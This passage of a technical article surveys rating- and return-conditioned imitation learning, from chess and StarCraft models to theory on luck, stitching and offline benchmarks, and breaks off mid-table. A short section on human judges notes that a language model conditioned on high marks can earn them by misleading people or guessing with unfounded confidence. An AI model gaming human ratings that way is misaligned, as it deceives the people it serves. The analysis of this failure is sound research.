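$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p),$$

where the last term is a penalty for departing from human-like play. The solution is

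$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for labels, with $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ in place of the probability of the label given the action. But conditioning on a high rating favours moves that strong players tend to make in similar positions, while search favours moves that turn out well in this particular position.

### Why a good predictor can be a weak player

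Researchers usually judge models of human play by move matching, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the person played. This is evidently a poor measure of strength. On 884,049 test positions, Allie matched 55.7% of moves and Maia 51.6%, yet the two performed equally against 2500-rated players. Adding search to Allie raised move matching by only 0.2 percentage points, to 55.9%, but raised performance against those players by almost 400 points.

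Move matching can miss a large difference in playing strength, partly because it counts every move equally, while a single blunder can decide a game. Suppose a strong player blunders on 1% of moves and a model of that player blunders on 3%. Over 40 moves, the player would avoid blundering in 67% of games and the model in only 30%. But removing the model's extra blunders would improve its move matching by at most two percentage points.

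Another reason is that the record contains the move but not the calculation behind it. Suppose four positions look alike to the network. A knight sacrifice wins in three of them, and strong players make it. It loses in the fourth, and strong players work this out and decline. If the network cannot tell the positions apart, its best prediction for a strong player is a 75% chance of the sacrifice in all four. It will then usually give away a knight in the fourth position, which none of its strong sources would do. A program that always picks the most likely move will do so every time.

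More generally, if $\varphi(x)$ stands for whatever the network can detect about a position $x$, its best prediction at rating $r$ is

$$q(a \mid x, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(a \mid X, r)\;\big|\;\varphi(X) = \varphi(x),\, r\,\big],$$

an average over the positions $X$ that it cannot distinguish from $x$. A perfectly accurate rating does not remove this average. It tells the network that a strong player is about to move, but not whether the sacrifice works.

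Some of what Allie's opponents wrote fits this account. A player rated 2038 said the sampling version's loss of a piece "seemed to come out of nowhere", and called it a bad sacrifice rather than a missed tactic. A player rated 1940 complained of non-obvious moves with no clear plan behind them. Many players noticed blunders late in the game, even though Allie matches human moves best at that stage. These are impressions from people who knew they were playing a program. The test positions provide better evidence. There, search improved the prediction of human moves only for players rated about 2300 and above, whose moves should depend most on calculation.

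A blunder may also lead Allie to predict more weak play, because Allie uses all the moves so far and a blunder is evidence that the player is having a bad game. An opponent rated 1640 remarked that Allie seemed to get weaker and "demotivated" as it lost, as a person might. This effect can't be the main cause of the shortfall, because Maia uses only the current position and performed no better.

### Cloning StarCraft players

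The results are similar in StarCraft II, a larger and messier game. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each step has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions, so even millions of recorded games cover few of the choices a player could make.

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained StarCraft agents on 1.4 million games between people. They kept only games by players with a rating, called MMR, above 3500, which is the top 22%. MMR is similar to Elo and runs from about 0 to 7000. During training, the network received the player's MMR as an input. When the agent played, they set this input to its highest value so that the agent would play its best.

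They then trained agents by behaviour cloning on different parts of the data and measured how often each agent beat a built-in computer opponent called "very hard". Each game gives two recordings, one from each side.

| Training data | Recordings | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
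| Players above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the best players made the agent much worse. Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of data, since a rating cutoff of 6000 leaves 2.3% of the recordings. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. An agent trained on 10% of the recordings did almost as well as one trained on all of them, but performance dropped considerably with less. They could do only one training run per setting, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

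Training on everything and then on the best games worked better than either alone. The original AlphaStar project had found the same. Its cloned agents, with a separate network for each of the game's three races, went from an Elo rating of 1280 to 1545 after this kind of additional training. (These ratings put the built-in opponent at 1000 and are not comparable with MMR.)

The gain from the additional training suggests that setting the MMR input to its maximum had not been enough to make the first agent play like the top players. That agent had already been trained on the top players' games, with their ratings attached, so if the input had been enough, further training on 21,836 recordings of their wins should have added little. But part of the gain may have come from keeping only the wins. And since all these agents had the MMR input at its maximum, the win rates do not measure how much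 the input itself contributed.

Mathieu and colleagues also tried conditioning on the result. They trained a cloning agent with the win or loss as an input, then set that input to a win whenever the agent played. This made no noticeable difference, and the input seemed to have no effect on the agent. They attribute this to the randomness that unpredictable opponents add, and to the fact that this kind of training can't combine good parts of different games.

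They also point out that a win is weak evidence of skill. The winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. Matchmaking weakens the evidence further because it pairs players of similar strength, so people at every level win about half their games. Asking for a high MMR should therefore shift the prediction towards stronger players, while asking for a win hardly does.

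The plain cloning agent reached an Elo rating of 1380, and additional training on top games raised it to 1485. The final AlphaStar, which went on to learn by playing, reached 2968. That is about 1,400 points above its nearest cloned counterpart, which was rated 1545, and at that gap the stronger side wins practically every game. But the final AlphaStar also used several orders of magnitude more computing power, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning by playing and how much from the extra computing.

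Mathieu and colleagues say cloning falls short because the cloned policy is a smoothed version of all the policies in the data, despite the MMR input. An ideal predictor with that input would smooth only over players at the requested rating. So either the network failed to separate the levels properly, or smoothing over the top players alone was enough to spoil their play, as in the knight sacrifice example. Their agents played against other programs, not rated people, so the results don't establish what MMR the agents played at.

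### Rating-conditioned models in 2026

Maia-3 is better than Allie at predicting people. With 79 million parameters and no search, it matched 57.1% of moves on the same test positions, and its advantage over earlier models grew with the players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues did not measure how well Maia-3 plays. The gains in playing strength that they report belong to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from games against itself and that uses the same network design. (The design is called Chessformer, but it has nothing to do with the ChessFormer models trained on weak players.)

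Badanin measured the strength of Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a 5.6-billion-parameter successor to Allie. He set the rating input of both to 2800 and had each play 1,000 games against a version of the Stockfish engine limited to a rating of 2000. Each model always played the legal move to which it gave the highest probability. Maia-3's measured rating was 2271 and Allie 2.0's was 2232.

These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, which differs from the Lichess scale the models learned, so the gap of more than 500 points does not mean the models fell that far short of the rating requested. The ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500, for instance, did not exceed 1500 in its own study but is rated 1733 here. The test also used only one setting per model, so it cannot show how much of the strength came from asking for 2800.

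The lack of search alone doesn't seem to explain what holds these models back. In Badanin's test, a network from Google DeepMind with only 9 million parameters reached a rating of 2403. It had learned from a chess engine's evaluations instead of human moves, and it compares the legal moves without searching any deeper. A larger version with 270 million parameters reached 2505.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between Maia-3 and a Leela network that shares its basic design, Chessformer. In a tournament that Monroe and colleagues ran, the Leela network finished 75 points above the same 270-million-parameter DeepMind network just by playing its most likely move. If that gap carries over to Badanin's scale, the Leela network would rate above 2500, while Maia-3 scored 2271. Maia-3 is less than half the size, which may account for some of the difference, but the main change is that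 it learned from people and the Leela network learned from an engine. A single pass through a network can evidently produce stronger play than Maia-3's, but strong players' moves seem to be a poor way to teach it, perhaps because they show so little of the calculation behind them.

### Asking in words

Other models take the rating as text. ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess games, books and forum posts, can read ratings from the header of a game file. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) gave it headers with the players' ratings and the time control. On positions from the Allie test set, it matched 43% of human moves, compared with 56% for Allie. It did much better at continuing a named opening, scoring 80% to 90%. ChessGPT is therefore a weak predictor of ordinary play at a stated rating, but these results do not isolate its response to the rating. Badanin measured its strength at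 1731.

Siu and Istead's own model, UniMaia, starts from a Leela network far stronger than most of the people whose moves it predicts. They froze that network and trained a second one to adjust its output according to a written prompt, which might give the players' ratings, their titles or an opening. The frozen network alone matched only 41% of human moves in the Allie positions. The adjustments raised this to 55%, so the conditioning here works mostly by making a strong player play more like a human.

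UniMaia's move probabilities changed fairly smoothly as Siu and Istead varied the rating in the prompt. But they measured only agreement with human moves, and UniMaia played no games, so we can't tell from their tests whether a prompt for 2500 produces play at that level. Even if it does, the skill could come from the underlying engine network, which did not learn it from human games.

CHSM8, Badanin's model, takes a free description of a playing style. He first trained it on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800, then taught it to follow descriptions of games by players rated at least 2200. In games, asking it to play better or worse had no measurable effect. It played at 1794 without a prompt, and its rating stayed within the margin of error when it was told to "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose". In an earlier version, eight prompts for strong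 play gave ratings from 1765 to 1836, and eight for weak play gave 1778 to 1839.

Badanin attributes this to the training data, in which no description had ever accompanied weak play, so the model had no contrast from which to learn what a request for weak play means. A label can steer a model only if the label varied in training along with the behaviour. The model did respond to prompts that named concrete bad habits. It dropped to a rating of 1605 when told to move instantly and ignore every threat, and to 1637 when told to bring out its queen early and push random pawns.

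Naming a particular great player in the prompt added little. When the prompt named the player whose game it was predicting, CHSM8 matched 56.2% of that player's moves, compared with 55.0% when the prompt named a different top player. Badanin also trained separate models on the games of 14 individual players. The Magnus Carlsen model played at 1903, indistinguishable from the 1890 of the model it started from. The Hikaru Nakamura model improved the most at predicting its player's moves, but it was also the only one to become measurably weaker, at 1850.

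General training on better players' games helped somewhat. Further training on 26 million games in which at least one player was rated 2200 or higher raised the 1837 base model to 1890, a gain of only about 50 points. In StarCraft, too, a cloned player improved when it was trained on a broad set of games and then on stronger ones.

### Ratings outside the data

Sutskever suggested asking a network what someone better than any real person would do. In chess, that would mean setting the rating above that of every player in the data, which none of the tests above did. Allie's 2500 is the level of the top 0.4% of Lichess players. Some people also have the 2800 rating that Badanin gave to Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, since the highest ratings on the site are around 3400.

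Allie's results give some reason to doubt that requesting a rating of 3200 would work. Without search, its strength had almost stopped rising well before the requested rating reached the top of the data, so it would have to start rising again. Search changed that by adding information about the position, not by raising the requested rating.

Siu and Istead asked UniMaia for ratings far below 600, the minimum on Lichess during the years it learned from. Its move probabilities shifted part of the way back towards stronger play instead of continuing to get worse. Siu and Istead attribute this to the frozen engine network that UniMaia is built on. A network trained only on human games has no engine to revert to, so an unfamiliar rating could just as easily make it play worse.

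## When does conditioning on a high return yield a good policy?

A chess rating averages over many games, so one lucky win barely changes it. But many datasets have no ratings and record only how well each attempt turned out. A model conditioned on those results can outperform all its sources if the same actions always lead to the same results. If luck also affects the results, conditioning on a high one can make the model worse than its average source, even with unlimited data.

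At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state. An episode is a run of $H$ such steps. The return from a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. An environment is deterministic if the state and action fix both the reward and the next state, and random otherwise.

### From recorded episodes to a policy

Return-conditioned imitation has four steps:

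1. Label every recorded step with the return that followed it. If the rewards in an episode were 1, 0 and 2, the labels are 3, 2 and 2.
2. Train a network to predict the recorded action from the state and the label.
3. When using the network, enter a high return as the label and take the action it predicts.
4. Lower the target as reward arrives. If the target was 3 and the agent has just received 1, ask for 2 next.

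Training relies on the principle, from *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), that a mediocre episode is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. The network can therefore learn from every episode, though it is never trained to maximise reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed much the same method at the same time. It is "upside down" because it takes rewards as inputs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts them. Schmidhuber's version also takes a time limit, so a command has the form "get this much reward within this many steps". It trains on every stretch of an episode, so 1,000 steps yield about half a million examples. In both papers, the agent alternates between training and collecting new episodes. In 2021, Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer applied the idea to fixed datasets, using a transformer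 that takes the sequence of past states, actions and returns as input.

A network can also learn to ignore the target, as the StarCraft agents seemed to do when Mathieu and colleagues gave them the game's result as an input. Kumar and colleagues got substantially better results when they used the target to multiply the network's internal signals instead of supplying it as one more input.

### What the conditioned policy does

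Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the recorded policy, meaning how often the sources as a group take action $a$ in state $s$, and let $f(s)$ be the return requested in that state. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the method produces the policy

$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g = f(s) \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g = f(s) \mid s)},$$

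where $g$ is the return that followed in the data. This is Bayes' rule with the return as the label. The factor after $\beta(a \mid s)$ compares how often the action led to the requested return with how often the sources got that return overall.

The factor depends only on how often an action produced the requested return, so an action that usually ends in disaster can still get a large factor.

### A guarantee for nearly deterministic environments

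Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy earns close to the return it is conditioned on if three conditions hold. They assume each reward lies between 0 and 1.

- **Near-determinism.** Each state and action has a usual reward and next state, and the outcome differs from these with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earn exactly the requested return.
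- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$, where $s'$ is the next state.

If $J(\pi_f)$ is the expected return of the conditioned policy and $s_1$ is the starting state, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The left-hand side is the shortfall, the return requested minus the return the policy earns on average. A rough argument explains the right-hand side. Unusual outcomes occur in at most a share $\epsilon H$ of the recorded episodes. In the worst case, all of those episodes hit the target and make up as much as $\epsilon H/\alpha$ of the episodes the policy imitates. Imitating one of them can leave the policy short by at most $H$, the largest possible return, so together they add at most $\epsilon H^2/\alpha$ to the shortfall. The remaining $2\epsilon H^2$ allows for unusual outcomes while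 the policy is in use.

Suppose episodes last 10 steps, the maximum return is 10, and one outcome in 1,000 is unusual. If 10% of episodes earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only 1% did, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for returns that few sources achieved, which are the ones people would most like to request.

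When $\epsilon$ is zero, the shortfall is zero no matter how rare the requested return is, provided it occurs in the data. The policy repeats the recorded episodes that earned that return. Asking for the best recorded return from each starting state therefore yields a policy at least as good as the best source for that state, and better if that source was inconsistent. For example, if someone solves a maze in the best possible way half the time, the policy can do so every time. In a deterministic environment, conditioning can thus clear even the task-by-task bar. The data need not come from experts, as long as somebody occasionally does well from start to finish.

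In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to rewards that vary continuously. With such rewards, two episodes may never earn exactly the same return, so coverage as defined above would be zero. They replace coverage with the density of recorded returns at the target, and find that the gap between the requested and actual return consists of a small bias and an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

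*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that keep collecting episodes and retraining on them. These agents become nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic and some further conditions hold. But in some environments that are already random, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the agent's success rate jump.

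### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble's average is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8.8$. If a share $p$ of the recorded agents gambled, a request for a return of 2 gives

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid g = 2) = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0 \times (1-p)} = 1.$$

The policy conditioned on a return of 2 gambles every time, even if only one source in a thousand did, and loses 8.8 on average. It correctly predicts that everyone who received 2 had gambled, but it imitates only the winners. More data would not change this, because the losers' records, which show why gambling is a bad idea, would still be labeled with a different return.

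Asking for a more modest return of 1 solves the problem here, because only the safe action ever returns exactly 1. This works only if the gamble and the safe action have no outcome in common. In an example from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), sources choose equally often among two gambles and a safe action that always returns 1. One of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. That gamble therefore accounts for a third of the episodes that returned 1, and a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes it a third of the time. The policy averages −0.17, although the safe action would have guaranteed 1.

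Sometimes no target return yields a good policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice equivalent to picking between two slot machines. Suppose the better machine pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the worse one on 10%, and the sources pull the better machine only 10% of the time. Wins then come equally often from both, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A policy conditioned on a win therefore picks each machine half the time and wins 50% of its pulls. That is much better than the sources' average of 18%, but always pulling the better machine would win 90%. Conditioning on a loss, the only other possible return, does worse. Training only on the winning episodes also gives 50%, so filtering has the same weakness as conditioning.

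In this theory, luck is anything that affects the return but that the agent neither controls nor sees. It includes an unpredictable opponent's choices, and it can include facts that are fixed but hidden. Paster and colleagues say conversation and driving can be random for this second reason. The knight sacrifice described earlier is a matter of luck for a network that cannot tell the positions apart. The same records can therefore contain more luck for a weak network than for a strong one.

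### When no single episode was good throughout

Conditioning can also fail in a deterministic environment if the good parts of a solution lie in different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a road network. Some recorded drivers start at A. Half drive to a junction and half go elsewhere. Those who reach the junction all take the wrong turn, so every driver from A earns 0. Other drivers start at B, go to the same junction, take the correct turn and earn 1.

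An agent that starts at A could earn 1 by driving to the junction and then copying the drivers from B. But every driver from A earned 0, so the data do not define what a policy conditioned on a return of 1 should do at A. A policy conditioned on a return of 0 drives to the junction half the time. Its target is still 0 when it arrives, so it copies the drivers who took the wrong turn and always earns 0.

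Plain behaviour cloning would do better than conditioning on the best return recorded at A. If equally many drivers started at A and at B, two thirds of those who reached the junction turned the right way. A cloned policy that sees only the current location would therefore earn 1 on a third of its attempts from A. Conditioning loses these successes because the return label separates the drivers who started at A from those who started at B.

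Combining parts of different episodes in this way is called stitching. Dynamic programming, on which much of ordinary reinforcement learning relies, does it by working backwards. In a deterministic environment it computes the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The right turn at the junction is worth 1, so driving from A to the junction is also worth 1, even though nobody who drove there from A earned anything. But neural networks trained this way are often unstable and hard to debug, which is much of the reason people try return conditioning.

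Stitching is even harder for a model that conditions on the whole episode. At the junction, its input includes the fact that it came from A, and no driver from A ever took the right turn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task. When the recorded behaviour near the start mostly led in a useful direction, a network that received only its current state could stitch, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added episodes that led away from the goal, the simpler network failed too. They conclude that it had succeeded by reproducing common behaviour, not by responding to the request. Like the Decision Transformer, language models condition on what came before, in their case all the text so far. Two documents with different openings therefore never reach the same state, and a model can combine them only by generalising.

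Relying on whole episodes can also require an impossible amount of data. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent first chooses between two options, which we can picture as rooms. Each correct choice then earns 1 in the better room and 0.5 in the worse one, until the first wrong choice, after which the agent earns nothing more. The sources choose correctly only 10% of the time in the better room, but 50% of the time in the worse one. An episode that earned 3 therefore probably took place in the worse room, since six correct choices at 50% are about 16 times as likely as three at 10%. Conditioning would select the better room only if the requested return exceeded the maximum possible in the worse one. In episodes of 20 steps, fewer than one in ten billion earns that much. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each individual step.

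### Removing luck from the label

If the trouble is that a high return may reflect luck, one remedy is to condition on something that luck does not affect. Paster and colleagues prove exactly what such a label must satisfy. A policy conditioned on a label $z$ reliably achieves it if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

In words, once we know what the agent has done, knowing the label must not help us infer how the environment responded. In the gambling example, the label "gambled" meets this condition, but a return of 2 does not, because it shows that the gamble paid off.

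The paper's method, ESPER, learns labels of this kind by sorting episodes into groups. It trains the sorting so that the groups help one network predict the agent's actions but make it harder for another to predict the environment's responses. It then labels each episode with its group's average return. In our example, the safe episodes get the label 1 and all the gambles, including the lucky ones, get −8.8. Requesting the highest label, 1, now produces the safe action every time.

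ESPER must learn a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that it may fail where this is too difficult. Its adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings, and the groups it finds can vary from run to run.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two quite different behaviours can have the same average return. A policy conditioned on that average would have to cover both and might mix them. Their method instead conditions on a learned description of the agent's future behaviour. During training, they penalise the description for containing information about rewards or next states beyond what the past and the current action already reveal. Another network estimates the average return for each description. To use the policy, they sample many descriptions and pick the one with the highest estimate.

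For the slot machines, such a description could include which machine the agent will pull but not whether it will pay. The estimates would then be 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy would choose the better machine. When Yang and colleagues ran this experiment with 1,000 recorded pulls, their method came close to the best possible result, while return conditioning and filtering still did not favor either machine. They prove that the policy's true average return equals the estimate, provided that the data match the environment, training is perfect and the description contains no information about chance outcomes. The proof does not show that the policy is the best possible one, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still cannot stitch.

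### Conditioning on estimated value

Schmidhuber warned in the original paper that "a few lucky past experiences" could mislead the method. One of his proposals was to replace each actual reward with the average reward for that state and action. If the next state is also random, finding the right averages takes dynamic programming. He notes that the method then adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning.

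Kumar and colleagues tried conditioning on the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the average for its state. They found this more effective than conditioning on the return, though it requires a second network to estimate the average. Conditioning on the advantage corrects for the luck of starting in a good state, but not for luck after the action, because their estimate of the advantage still uses the actual return of a single episode.

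If half the sources gamble, the average return is −3.9. A winning gamble has an estimated advantage of 5.9 and the safe action has one of 4.9, so conditioning on the highest advantage still selects the gamble. The gamble's advantage falls to −4.9 only when we average over wins and losses. But someone with reliable averages for every action could take the action with the highest average, so conditioning on the averages would add little except to keep the policy close to recorded behaviour.

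An easier option is to leave the labels alone and find a good target by trial. Wachi and colleagues do this for simulated robots that must earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. They start from a target known to be safe, measure how the policy behaves, and use a statistical model to choose the next target. Their method met the limit in all nine tasks, while a standard policy that used the limit as its target exceeded it in two. In the first gambling example, a few trials would show that asking for 1 is better than asking for 2. But the slot machines have no good target, and trials require new interaction with the environment, which may be expensive or dangerous.

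### Asking for the best return from here

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses stitching by dropping the consistency condition. In every state, its method conditions on the highest return recorded from that state onwards, instead of lowering the initial target as reward arrives. An agent starting from A would still begin with a target of 0 and reach the junction half the time. But at the junction its target would rise to 1, because drivers from B earned 1 from there, and it would take the right turn. Its success rate would rise from zero to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that a version that looks further ahead can find the best policy the data support, which previously required dynamic programming.

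This repair doesn't solve the problem of luck and can make it worse. Liu and colleagues state a theorem that their policy is always at least as good as any policy with a consistent target. The theorem fails for the gamble, where outcomes are random. The highest return on record is 2, so their policy gambles and averages −8.8, while a policy with a consistent target of 1 plays safe and gets a return of 1. The theorem therefore requires deterministic outcomes. For random environments, Liu and colleagues also show that a policy learned from limited data approaches the one they would get from unlimited data, but in this example the unlimited-data policy gambles.

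In large environments, where few states recur, a second model has to estimate the highest return. A training setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly that model's estimates favour the top of the recorded range. In a navigation task where 10% of the episodes showed the good route, stitching succeeded with a setting of 0.95 but not with 0.85. When only 1% showed it, stitching required a setting of 0.99. The right value depends on how rare good returns are, which users may not know, and too high a value can make the model fit outliers.

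### Luck when a person judges a text

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Adding the token fully determines the next state, so randomness can come only from the reward or from outside the text. If a fixed program checks the answer, the same text always gets the same score. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts mathematics with symbolic checkers and code with deterministic tests as deterministic in this sense, and treats responses from outside tools as a possible source of randomness.

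A human judge makes the reward random, because another reader, or the same reader on another day, might have given a different mark. Luck is the difference between the mark a text received and the average mark it would get from all possible judges. Suppose every reader gives a plain answer 4 out of 5, while a provocative answer gets 5 from a fifth of readers and 1 from the rest, for an average of 1.8. If each text has one judge, a model asked for a 5 will always give the provocative answer. Using the average of ten judges as the label nearly removes the problem, since the provocative answer would then score higher than the plain one less than once in 10,000 times.

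As with voting, adding more judges does not remove a mistake that most of them share. If a confident falsehood impresses nearly everyone, it will reliably get high marks, so a model conditioned on high marks can get them by misleading people.

Luck can also come from what the model does not know, even with a perfectly consistent grader. Suppose that some writers admit when they don't know an answer and always get 3 out of 5. Others guess confidently, and get 5 for the 30% of guesses that are right and 1 for the rest. If a recorded question comes up again, the model can safely copy a right guess, because it would still be right. On a new question whose answer it doesn't know, the model can copy only the manner of answering. Confident guesses sometimes earned a 5 and admissions never did, so a model asked for a 5 will guess with unfounded confidence. If the labels instead gave the average mark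 for each manner of answering, guessing would be labeled $0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 2.2$ and admitting ignorance 3, so a model asked for the highest label would admit that it doesn't know.

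## How does return conditioning perform on data of mixed quality?

On recordings that mix poor and expert behaviour, return conditioning usually beats plain behaviour cloning by a wide margin, but cloning only the best episodes often does about as well. When good episodes are scarce, methods that estimate the value of each action can do better than return conditioning or cloning the best episodes, but they need more careful tuning.

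### The standard test

Much of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of datasets, many of which record simulated robots learning to run. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used three kinds:

- medium: a million steps by a policy that scores about a third as much as an expert;
- medium-replay: everything an agent did while it was learning to reach that medium level;
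- medium-expert: a million steps by the medium policy and a million by an expert.

Other researchers add a dataset of random behaviour. On the usual scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

Studies on these datasets compare plain cloning, filtered cloning, return conditioning and value-based offline reinforcement learning. Filtered cloning keeps only the best episodes, typically the top 10% by return. Value-based methods estimate the value of each action, usually by dynamic programming, and favour those with the highest estimates. Their main weakness is that they can overrate actions that rarely appear in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the value-based method in most of these comparisons, guards against this by keeping its estimates low.

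### Conditioning against filtering

Chen and colleagues compared their Decision Transformer with cloning different shares of the data. Cloning all the data scored an average of 39.5 across eight medium and medium-replay datasets, while cloning the top 40% scored 49.4 and cloning the top 10% scored 56.7. The Decision Transformer's eight scores average 54.9, although the paper reports 56.1. On these tasks, cloning only the top 10% improved scores as much as conditioning did.

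Chen and colleagues call filtering unrealistic because finding the best share of the data to keep requires trying policies out in the environment. But return conditioning also requires choosing a target return. They based their targets on expert performance, except for the HalfCheetah robot, where they found that half the expert's return worked better.

Filtering did much worse when data were scarce. For four Atari video games, Chen and colleagues used 1% of a learning agent's recordings, or 500,000 steps. A score of 100 matches the level of a professional player.

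| Game | Plain cloning | Cloning the top 10% | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 138.9 | 28.5 | 267.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 17.3 | 6.6 | 15.4 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 85.2 | 2.5 | 106.1 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The filter left only about 50,000 steps, which were too few to learn to play from. The StarCraft agents similarly did worse when they trained only on top players. The Decision Transformer could also use the weaker episodes to learn what the games look like and how they work. Its advantage over plain cloning is less certain, because it had none in Qbert and its Breakout score varied by almost 100 points between training runs.

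The method succeeded even on data with no skilled source. In a task called Key-to-Door, an agent earns a reward only if it picks up a key in one room, crosses an empty second room, and reaches a door in a third. Agents acting at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. Given 10,000 random episodes, a plain clone succeeded 1.6% of the time, the Decision Transformer 94.6%, and a clone trained on only the successful episodes 95.1%.

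CQL scored only 13.3%, because it has to carry the value of the key back through every step between the key and the door. It also failed when Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each episode. On the medium-expert data for a hopping robot, delaying the reward cut CQL's score from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. Return conditioning uses the episode's total reward, so the timing of the reward matters little.

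### Does asking for more produce more?

Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return and recorded what the Decision Transformer achieved. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the robots. Seaquest is the only task they name where they could request a higher return than the best recorded episode had earned, which they take as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the model reached only 2.5% of a professional's score in that game, so at most this result shows that a weak player can improve on very weak records.

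In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on the medium-expert data for a walking robot reproduced either the medium policy or the expert, and nothing in between. When they asked for a return of 100, it achieved about 70, and when they asked for 110, it achieved about 105.

The difference probably comes from the data. Chen and colleagues' robot test used medium-replay datasets, which record an agent passing through many levels of skill. The medium-expert data contain only two levels, with few examples between them. A user who does not know this could set a target of 100, expect an expert, and get the medium policy. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for every task, and they describe choosing it without trials as an open problem. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) still describes the standard method as one in which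 a human specifies the target.

### Letting the model choose a likely target

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, had the model choose its own target. They trained one transformer with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps recorded from agents at every stage of learning. Their model predicts the return as well as the action. At each step it first estimates how likely each return $R$ is from the current position, and then draws one with probability

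$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, \ldots) \propto P(R \mid \ldots)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

The exponential favours high returns, and the factor before it keeps the target realistic. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10 and let returns run from −20 to 100, so every extra 12 points multiplies a return's weight by about 2.7. If the model gives one return a thousandth of the probability of another, that return has to be 83 points higher to be equally likely to be drawn. At every step, the model draws a new target and predicts an action for it, so the target can rise when the game goes well. A simpler version, which drew 128 returns and kept the highest, worked about as well.

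The model scored 126% of human level across the 41 games, compared with 101% for the training data. Both figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the results to limit the effect of extreme games. The model beat a clone with the same design in 31 games, but separate agents, each trained on a single game, did better than the model. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run at this size, but five runs of a smaller model differed by only about five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 126% and 101%.

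Training on only the top 10% of episodes improved the clone but made the conditioned model worse, and the conditioned model trained on all episodes beat the filtered clone. This agrees with the smaller Atari experiment but not with the robot datasets, where filtering did as well as conditioning. The robot datasets are large for a fairly narrow task. Bad episodes are more useful for training a model that has to learn 41 games from images, because they still show how each game works.

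### Which design choices matter

Emmons and colleagues compared the methods more widely and reran several of them. Their approach, RvS, uses a plain network with two hidden layers instead of a transformer. They conditioned one version on the return and another on a goal, such as a location to reach. In the AntMaze task, a four-legged robot has to get through a maze. In the Kitchen task, a robot arm that has learned from human demonstrations has to do several chores in a row.

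| Data | Plain cloning | Best episodes only | Decision Transformer | RvS, return | RvS, goal | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | – | 10.1 |
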